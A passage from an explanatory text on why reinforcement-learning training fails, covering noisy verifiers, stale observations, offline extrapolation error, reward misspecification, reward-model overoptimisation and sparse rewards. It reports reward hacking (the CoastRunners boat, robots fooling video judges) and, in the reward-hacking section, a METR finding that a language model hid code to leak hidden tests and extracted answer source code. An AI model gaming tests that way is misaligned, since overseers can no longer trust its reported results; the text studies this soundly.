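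### Correcting for noise

Engineers can compensate for errors if they know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for doing this when J is positive.

Their backward correction replaces each observed reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. A right answer then gets 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. A perfect grader would give the same averages. The individual rewards vary more, though, and the variation grows as the denominator, J, approaches zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, every answer gets either 5 or −5.

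The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by b and for a rejected answer by b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5 for wrong ones. On average, the update therefore makes wrong answers less likely without directly reinforcing right ones. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, right answers become more likely, so the policy moves in the same direction as it would with perfect rewards.

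Applying the backward correction before GRPO rescales the rewards has no effect, because the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and the rescaling undoes both changes. Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying their corrections after the point where GRPO would normally rescale the rewards.

They first tested both methods on mathematics problems with artificial noise (a = 0.1, b = 0.2), and accuracy came close to that of training with perfect rewards. They then turned to the real mistakes of a rule-based checker, which tends to reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. To estimate b during training, they had a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the uncorrected checker. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average rose from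 31.6% to 33.7%.

Replacing the rule-based checker with a language-model judge lowered the average score for all four models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.7%, below the 12.6% it had scored before training. Cai and colleagues note that such judges are easily misled by superficial features and accept too many wrong answers.

Estimating b also takes some care. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based system rejected were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, not the false-negative rate, which is a share of the correct ones. Suppose every accepted answer is correct. If the checker rejects 60 answers out of 100, and 38% of those are correct, it has rejected about 23 of 63 correct answers, and b is about 0.36. If it rejects only 20, the same 38% gives a b of less than 0.09.

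### Random and systematic errors

Random errors tend to average out. A grader that makes random mistakes on 20% of answers may reject a good solution once and accept it the next time. Over thousands of rollouts, right answers still receive more reward than wrong ones, so the policy improves, but more slowly.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer or the problem, so they don't average out, and the policy can learn the feature. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges wrongly accepted between 35% and 66.8% of answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A judge might accept 90% of all answers containing such a phrase, right or wrong, and give the correct verdict on 90% of the others. If 5% of answers contain the phrase at the start of training, the judge accepts 14% of wrong answers (a = 0.14) and rejects 10% of right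 ones (b = 0.1), so J = 0.76, which looks safe. But the phrase raises a wrong answer's chance of a reward from 10% to 90%, so training makes it more common. Once every answer contains it, a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and J = 0, and right answers are rewarded no more often than wrong ones. An engineer who measured J only before training would miss the problem.

A wrong answer key is also a systematic error, at least for its own problem. In the earlier example, the key lists 1/3 where the right answer is 1/2. Suppose that of the policy's eight answers, five are 1/2, one is 1/3 and two are something else. Only the 1/3 earns a reward. GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and gives each of the other seven, including the five right ones, about −0.38. For this problem b is 1, so J can't be above zero however reliable the verifier is.

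If 10% of the answer keys in a dataset are wrong, J may be 1 on nine problems out of ten, but it is zero or negative on the tenth. This is quite different from a grader that errs at random on 10% of all answers. *Rate or Fate?* flipped each verdict independently, so its experiment models such a grader better than a faulty key. The difference may partly explain why correcting the examples helped in Zhu and Kang's experiment but a noise-tolerant version of GRPO didn't.

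Scattered wrong answer keys may still do limited harm, because the correct keys for similar problems counteract them. Keys that share a mistake are more dangerous. If the person who wrote them always rounded to a whole number, the policy would learn to round.

Cai and colleagues also tested systematic errors. They set the false-negative rate to 0.05 for answers in standard formats and 0.45 for answers in risky ones, such as decimals, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 for both. A fixed calculation on the text decided each verdict, so identical answers to a problem always got the same verdict. J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), and random noise at those rates should only have slowed learning. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dropped from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it, so a positive J does not guarantee improvement when the errors follow a pattern.

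With the corrections, the model reached 31.2% (backward) and 31.9% (forward). The recovery is surprisingly full because the formulas assume that errors are equally likely for every answer and can remove only the average bias. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's usual rescaling of the rewards, which may explain part of the improvement. A run with neither the rescaling nor the corrections would test this.

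### Corrupted and stale observations

A policy can also receive a correct reward for an action it chose based on false information. The update then changes how the policy responds to what it observed, rather than to the true situation.

*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, describes how out-of-date records can mislead a sales agent, a language model that practises on a simulated customer database. Under heavy load, a caching bug makes the database return records that are several minutes old. If the agent has just moved a deal to the next stage, the old record may still show the previous one. The agent then moves the deal again and incurs a penalty, even though the action was sensible given what it could see. After enough such episodes, according to Auriel W, the agent learns to avoid the proper sales process and send harmless follow-up emails instead.

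She lists other faults of this kind from her work on training language models:

- If a request takes too long, some environments silently return a default value instead of an error. The agent learns that the request always succeeds, so it never learns to try again.
- An environment may fail to reset fully between episodes, so the agent earns rewards or penalties for things that happened in the previous one.
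- Practice data may be cleaner than real data. An agent that has never seen a typo or a missing field may fail when it meets one in use.

Auriel W advises making the environment stop with an error when something breaks and discarding the episode, because losing an episode does less harm than learning from a false one. Her rule of thumb is that if the environment fails in more than 5% of episodes, developers should repair it before blaming the model. This advice is based on a practitioner's observations rather than an experiment, so the 5% is not a measured limit. A rare fault that always penalises the same correct action could also do more damage than a frequent one that occurs at random.

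Robots have the same problem with delays. If a warehouse robot moves at one metre per second and its camera image arrives 0.3 seconds late, everything it passes is 30 centimetres from where it appears to be. When the delay is constant, the policy can learn to compensate, but if a technician later installs a faster camera, the robot will miss by up to 30 centimetres in the other direction. A varying delay is harder to compensate for, because the same image may require different actions.

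Observation faults are hard to recognise from the outcome. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable for the cup, or the arm may have moved too late. All three produce the same missed grasp. They point out that telling these causes apart requires evidence from the components involved, such as a record of when each image was taken and when the arm moved. Logs that store only the action and the reward don't contain that evidence.

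### Experience missing from the log

In offline learning, every entry in a log can be correct and the policy may still fail because of what the log leaves out. Many offline algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the policy takes action a in state s and carries on from there. For each logged step, with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

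r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ that the policy could take next. Some of those actions may never occur in the log. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. With invented numbers, it works like this for the warehouse robot:

1. The human drivers in the log always took the right-hand aisle at a certain junction, which led to a reward of 10. The network learns this value correctly.
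2. The log has no entries for the left-hand aisle, but the network still produces a value for it, based on whatever looks similar. Suppose it estimates 14. The true value is 2, because pallets block the way.
3. To value the step that leads to the junction, the algorithm takes the higher of the two estimates. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, it arrives at 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. The right figure is 0.9 × 10 = 9.
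4. Further updates pass the error back to earlier steps, so the whole route to the junction looks better than it is.
5. The finished policy drives to the junction, turns left and gets stuck.

The estimate for the unseen aisle could just as well have been too low, but the algorithm would then have ignored it, so it would have done no harm. Taking the maximum selects the estimates that are too high. With many unseen actions, at least one is likely to be overestimated.

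An online learner makes the same mistake, but it lowers its estimate after it turns left and receives a reward of 2. An offline learner cannot correct the estimate this way because it cannot try the action. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that the error can even be useful in online learning, because it leads the policy to try new actions.

Logged data can cause errors in two ways besides missing actions. When outcomes are partly random, a few recordings can misrepresent the odds. The network also fits the most common situations in the log best, and the new policy may encounter different ones.

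Fujimoto and colleagues ran three experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard algorithm called DDPG. In each, an offline policy learned from data that another policy had collected. The first used a million steps that another DDPG policy had recorded during its own training, with a lot of random variation added to its actions. The second used a million steps by an expert. In the third, two policies trained side by side on the same growing log, which only one of them was collecting. The offline policy did much worse than the policy that had collected the data in all three experiments. In the third, it fell behind in every trial even though both policies had the same algorithm and the same data. The policy trained on expert data soon started to choose actions that the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn.

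Fujimoto and colleagues then kept the logs and changed the algorithm. Their batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains an additional network to propose actions that resemble those in the log, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. At the junction, it would propose only right turns. On the same three tasks, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. Trained on 100,000 steps from an expert made to act at random 30% of the time, it did far better than that expert. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that, in simple environments without randomness, a basic version of the method does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, starting from any state in the log.

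So thin coverage causes this kind of failure only when the algorithm relies on values for actions it has no data about. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same pattern on Atari games, where algorithms that did not account for this did poorly on logs with little variety and a version of BCQ did best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other, later methods that avoid the failure by making deliberately cautious value estimates or by learning only from actions in the log.

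Under the working definition, the failures in the Hopper experiments were training failures, because a different algorithm removed them while the data stayed the same. But better data can also remove such failures. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, reports on ExORL, a project that had an agent explore without any reward and added rewards to the log afterwards. On these varied data, ordinary algorithms outperformed the specialised offline ones. In such a case, changing either the algorithm or the data is enough. How the variety comes about probably matters, since adding random variation to a single policy's actions wasn't enough for DDPG in Hopper.

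When the log leaves out actions that a good policy needs, the fault is in the data, and no algorithm can make up for every such gap. If the left-hand aisle had been the faster one, BCQ would still have gone right, because nothing in the log resembled a left turn. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) reviews the theory of what a log has to cover, including cases that no offline algorithm can solve without an impractically large amount of data.

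A bigger log does not always make offline learning succeed. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. Simulated robots had to rearrange cubes, solve a puzzle by pressing buttons, or walk through a large maze. The researchers made the data as favourable as they could by giving the policies exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out test goals unlike those in the log. Even so, none of the methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest one, which had eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the log grew, and a network about 35 times larger didn't solve the problem either.

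Park and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tasks. Each value estimate builds on the estimate for the next step, so small errors accumulate over thousands of steps. They also ran a simpler test on a chain of up to 4,096 states, each with one correct action, using logs that covered the whole chain. As the chain grew, a standard algorithm got worse faster than a version that looked 64 steps ahead at a time. On the longest chain, that version needs only 64 estimates in a row instead of 4,096. Methods that reduced the number of successive estimates in this way also did considerably better on the robot tasks, with the same data and networks of the original size.

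The bottleneck for these tasks was therefore the algorithm. Park and colleagues also checked that the log contained enough variety, by showing that data from the same source were enough for near-perfect results with fewer cubes. That check is weaker evidence than the improvement from a different algorithm on the same log, because every extra cube multiplies the number of possible arrangements. A team with a real robot would need to run its own comparison, since its log is likely to have the gaps and blurred images that Park and colleagues took care to exclude.

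## Misspecified rewards and weak rewards

A policy can fail because of its reward even when its tasks are sound, its observations are clean and its labels are correct. A misspecified reward ranks behaviours differently from how the designers would, so the policy may behave worse as it gets better at earning reward. A weak reward may rank behaviours correctly, but it is so rare, flat or noisy that the policy hardly learns. Both cause training failures under the working definition. The distinction matters because rewarding partial progress, a common fix for a weak reward, can produce a misspecified one.

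### When a reward can be hacked

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a substitute, or proxy, that they can measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for when this is risky. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the system could adopt some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

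J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Training that moves from π′ to π then raises the proxy and makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no set of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worth less to the owner.

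That safety depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half the days, and does nothing else, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The first robot now scores higher than the second under the proxy, but lower under the true reward.

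Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The same result holds when only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward are considered. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, but a neural network's action probabilities can usually vary continuously, which makes its set of possible policies infinite.

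Skalse and colleagues themselves call this condition "arguably too strict". If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change, that behaviour would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, so the two rewards would count as hackable even though no training run would ever find that behaviour. Hackability therefore means only that hacking is possible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

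The best-known case fits both definitions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

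More or cleaner experience would only have made the agent better at circling, because it already observed the game accurately and received the points that the game awards.

### What happens as policies become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) tested whether more capable agents exploit such flaws more. They built nine misspecified proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies included the right goals but weighted them wrongly. Others replaced a goal with a different measure, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right thing in too small an area. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored them by the true reward.

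The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while the larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 22 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 25, and the average over all 21 is 23.8. Stopping therefore gives a higher proxy reward, even though the car on the ramp never completes its commute.

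The quality of the agent's information mattered as well as model size. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward left out the political cost of restrictions. When Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about infections, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. An engineer might blame the new data for this drop, although the fault was in the proxy reward.

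Misspecified proxies don't always cause harm. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible generally kept working as networks grew, because larger networks flew better and also earned more points. Some agents, though, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. But the abrupt changes in the other simulations mean that a good result with a small network is poor evidence that the reward will work for a large one.

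Recent language models exploit tests in ways that their designers have to detect case by case. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

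The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

This was a test, so the scores weren't used to train the model. But the automatic score is a proxy for solving the task as intended, and here the two differ by a factor of more than 20. If developers trained a model on similar tasks and rewarded every pass, they would reinforce the cheating. The result doesn't establish why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. A reward like that is one plausible cause, but METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

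### How far to optimise a learned reward

In RLHF the proxy is a trained model, and researchers can measure how far a policy can be optimised against it before true performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead of humans to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

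They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the original policy's. Relative to the starting point, the gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. It followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and α differs from one method to the other, as does β. In both formulas, the gold score first rises and then falls, even as the proxy score continues to rise.

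Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak occurs at about 1,400 answers. Sampling 60,000 answers, more than forty times as many, raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gain to 1.16. At d = 5 the gain is zero. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

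Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

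Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. For the gold score to fall, the errors must have some other form. For example, they may be larger for the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

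Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score attainable at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The amount of preference data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

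Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

This result comes from a simplified model in which each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

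According to the formula, once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original policy brings no more gain, and the developers need more data to improve the policy further. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8. The improvement grows with the square root of log M, so it rises by only about 22%, as long as K is large enough to use the extra data.

This makes an over-optimised reward model hard to classify. The gold model's labels were all correct by construction, and stopping earlier would have avoided the fall, which suggests a training failure. But more comparisons would also have helped, so a team that had collected far fewer than it planned could reasonably call it a data failure.

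Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the peak in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. The curves above show that developers can predict the peak when they have a gold score. With real users they don't have one, so they have to keep collecting fresh human judgements during training to notice that quality has started to fall.

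### Groups without a learning signal

A weak reward causes the opposite problem, because the policy gets too little information to improve. GRPO, for example, makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a group without an update is therefore

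p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For a question that the policy solves 2% of the time, with groups of eight, this is 0.02⁸ + 0.98⁸, or about 85%. For one it solves half the time, it is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. Larger groups help, but hard questions need very large ones:

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

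The formula gives the same result for success rates of 2% and 98%, but losing the update matters much less at 98%, where the policy already answers the question correctly almost every time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the most widely used remedy, dynamic sampling. The training software generates more groups than it needs, discards those in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The researchers were mainly concerned with questions that had become too easy, because these become more common during training and leave fewer useful groups in each batch. When they added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to a 32-billion-parameter model's training,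 the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. Dynamic sampling might not have added 8 points without the earlier changes.

They also changed how training handles answers cut off at the length limit. Penalizing these answers can give sound reasoning the same reward as rambling. Leaving them out of the update raised the score from 30 to 36.

Dynamic sampling requires extra computation. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project on judging image quality, found that 15.75% of its GRPO groups gave no signal. Dynamic sampling reduced this to zero and slightly improved the results, but it needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time. The researchers went back to plain GRPO for their final system because they couldn't spare the extra time.

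Dynamic sampling also changes which questions the policy trains on. Suppose half of a question set has a success rate of 2% and the other half 50%. About 15% of the answer groups for the hard questions and 99% of those for the easier ones pass the filter, so hard questions make up only 13% of the training batches. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this drift towards questions of medium difficulty and instead generates more answers for the hard ones, which also takes a lot of computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one right and one wrong answer to a question takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50% and about 50 at 2%.

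*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different criticism, that on hard questions dynamic sampling strengthens the average update against a wrong answer far more than the average update in favour of a right one. It argues that the policy therefore learns what to avoid instead of what to do. The calculation is plausible, because nearly all the discarded groups contain only wrong answers, which had no effect on the update. But the positive and negative advantages within each remaining group still add up to zero, so the filter doesn't change the balance between them.

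### Partial credit

Developers can make the reward more informative instead of looking for groups with different rewards. A coding model could receive a reward equal to the fraction of tests its program passes, and the warehouse robot could receive a partial reward for picking up the box. Eight failed attempts would then usually receive different scores, and the policy could learn from the better ones.

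The new reward, the fraction of tests passed, may rank attempts wrongly. Suppose nine of ten tests check ordinary inputs and the tenth checks the difficult case that the task is about. A program that ignores the difficult case scores 0.9, while a nearly correct one that crashes because of a typing error scores 0. If no program in the group passes every test, the update favours ignoring the difficult case.

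With GRPO, even a small partial credit can strongly influence training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The full reward outweighs the partial credit only in groups where some answer earns the full reward, and such groups are rare on hard tasks.

In the boat race, the targets along the route worked as partial credit for getting round the course, but the agent could collect the same credit repeatedly without getting any further. Potential-based shaping prevents this. It gives each state a potential Φ, such as the distance covered so far, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. A boat that returned to its starting point would lose what it had gained. Over a whole run, if the potential at the end counts as zero, the additions cancel except for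 −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The cancellation also limits its use. It can help a learner that assigns credit to each step, but GRPO usually scores whole answers. Eight failed answers to one question start from the same state, so their total rewards would again be equal and the policy would again learn nothing from them.

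Another approach is to give partial credit only when the final answer is correct. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends adding partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and making it depend on correctness if the policy starts to exploit it. In one of his runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. If the condition is strict, however, a policy that never gets the answer right again earns nothing for its progress.

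### Long tasks

Rewards tend to become weaker as tasks get longer. Suppose a delivery takes 200 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the robot gets each step right 98% of the time. It completes about 1.8% of its deliveries (0.98²⁰⁰). Even though the robot is good at every step, a group of eight attempts gives no signal 87% of the time because every attempt fails.

Even when there is a signal, it is hard to tell which steps caused it. GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so a delivery that goes wrong at step 150 also penalizes the 149 good steps before it. Over many rollouts these errors partly average out, because good steps occur more often in successful attempts. But if the policy takes some step the same way in every rollout, comparing rollouts cannot show whether that step helped.

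How the software averages the loss over tokens also matters. The original GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. *DAPO* gives every token equal weight, partly because the older method did too little to discourage repetition and gibberish in very long answers. The change added only one point to the AIME score, though the researchers also found that it made training more stable.

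A separate score for each step would identify the mistake more directly, but developers need a way to produce those scores. An algorithm can learn to estimate the value of each step, though in Park and colleagues' robot tasks the errors in these estimates accumulated as the tasks got longer. Developers can also have a model judge progress, which gives the policy another proxy to exploit.

### Telling the two apart

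Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, used a judge of this kind to train robots. SOLE-R1 is a model that watches video of a robot and estimates its progress on a task, and this estimate is the robot's only reward. The researchers compared it with other models in the same role on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a can. Each robot started with random movements and received no demonstrations.

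To analyse the failures, they compared perceived success, the highest progress that the judge reported, with true success, which they measured separately and never showed to the robot. This gives four combinations:

| | High true success | Low true success |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived success** | The training works | Reward hacking |
| **Low perceived success** | The judge misses real successes | The signal is too weak, or something else prevents learning |

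Robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 or Gemini mostly failed by reward hacking. They found positions that the judge wrongly scored as success, for instance with the gripper close enough to an object to look as if it was holding it. Robots trained on rewards from SOLE-R1 more often failed with low scores on both measures. The judge correctly scored these attempts as failures, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to guide learning. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

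In a manual review of failures, false perception of success was the main error in 42% of cases with GPT-5 and 9% with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as the moment of contact. All the judges also gave some partial credit to robots that only looked close to the goal.

Schroeder and colleagues then retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its training removed. Trained without written reasoning about each moment of the video, it produced flatter rewards, and more robots failed with low scores on both measures. When the researchers left out real failed attempts and kept only near-expert recordings, some of them partly reversed, reward hacking increased substantially. The training data now contained too few failures, so SOLE-R1 overrated robots that were near the goal, which made the reward misspecified.

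Low perceived and low true success can have causes other than a weak reward, such as an impossible task, a broken learning algorithm or a robot that can't reach the object. In many of these failures, SOLE-R1's rewards correlated poorly with true progress, so some of the rewards were probably inaccurate as well as weak. Comparing perceived and true success also requires an independent measure of success, which the simulators supplied but many real projects lack.

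Verma bases his advice for language models on similar signs. If the reward rises while results on a separate evaluation fall, he says to inspect the components of the reward. If the reward is stuck at zero, he first checks the variation within groups and the code that extracts the answer, because correct answers that the code can't read also get zero reward. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved tasks stays flat, he asks whether the model can do the task at all.

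### When every task is too hard

Suppose a team trains a small coding model on 1,000 real software bugs, with a reward of 1 if all tests pass. The tasks are solvable, and the tests and descriptions are correct, but the model almost never succeeds. One engineer blames the sparse reward, and another blames the task set for being too hard for this model. Dynamic sampling, which discards tasks where every attempt gets the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full, won't show which engineer is right. If the success rate is zero on every task, the batch will never fill.

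Both engineers may find evidence for their view, because the model may start to learn if the team adds partial credit and keeps the tasks, or if it adds easier bugs and keeps the reward. Some researchers describe the same remedy both as a fix to the data and as a fix to the reward. *DSPO* (2025), which filters out groups with identical rewards, presents this filtering as curating a good dataset for each update and as turning a sparse reward into a dense one.

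Whether this is a data failure depends on what the tasks were for. If the team chose them as practice material, it is a data failure, because the team should have selected tasks this model could learn from. If a customer needs exactly these 1,000 bugs fixed, the list is part of the specification and can't be wrong. The team then has to change the training, for example by giving partial credit or allowing many more attempts per bug. Either way, the team should judge the result on the bugs it cares about, because a model can improve on easier tasks or earn partial credit without fixing any of them.

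It also matters whether the success rate is low or zero. At 0.1%, a bug needs about 1,000 attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. The team could also save that success for later use. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that adds an earlier correct answer to a group when all the new ones are wrong. At zero, there are no successes to find or reuse. A short test can't distinguish the two cases, since 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6% at the 95% confidence level.

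Both engineers may be wrong if the model is too small. Verma had this problem when he trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in complete software projects. After several attempts, training was stable but the model still wasn't learning, so he switched to distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

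## When the learning process itself breaks down

A training run can fail even when its reward is sound and informative and its data are correct. The network's estimates may grow without limit, or the network may stop learning from new experience. The policy may stop trying alternatives. Two programs may also compute different outputs from the same network. These are training failures under the working definition, but engineers can easily mistake them for data failures, because a policy that has broken down produces bad rollouts, which then fill the logs.

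### Divergence

In the earlier warehouse example, the robot overestimated an aisle it had never tried, and the error spread to earlier steps but stayed finite. Value estimates can also diverge, meaning that they keep growing for as long as training continues. The risk arises when an algorithm combines three things, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping: the algorithm corrects one estimate by comparing it with another estimate, instead of waiting for the actual outcome.
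- Function approximation: a single network produces all the estimates, so changing one of them also changes others.
- Off-policy data: the experience comes from a different policy, so some steps may be far more common in it, or far rarer, than they would be for the policy that is learning.

Suppose a robot moves from position 1 to position 2 and then stops, without earning a reward, so both positions have a true value of 0. The network has only one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of position 1 as w and position 2 as 2w. The starting value of w is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.1. The log contains only the move from position 1 to position 2.

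1. The target for position 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is higher than the current estimate of 1.
2. The algorithm moves w a tenth of the way to the target, to 1.08.
3. This also raises the estimate for position 2 to 2.16, so the next target is 1.944.
4. Every update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates it is about 2,200.

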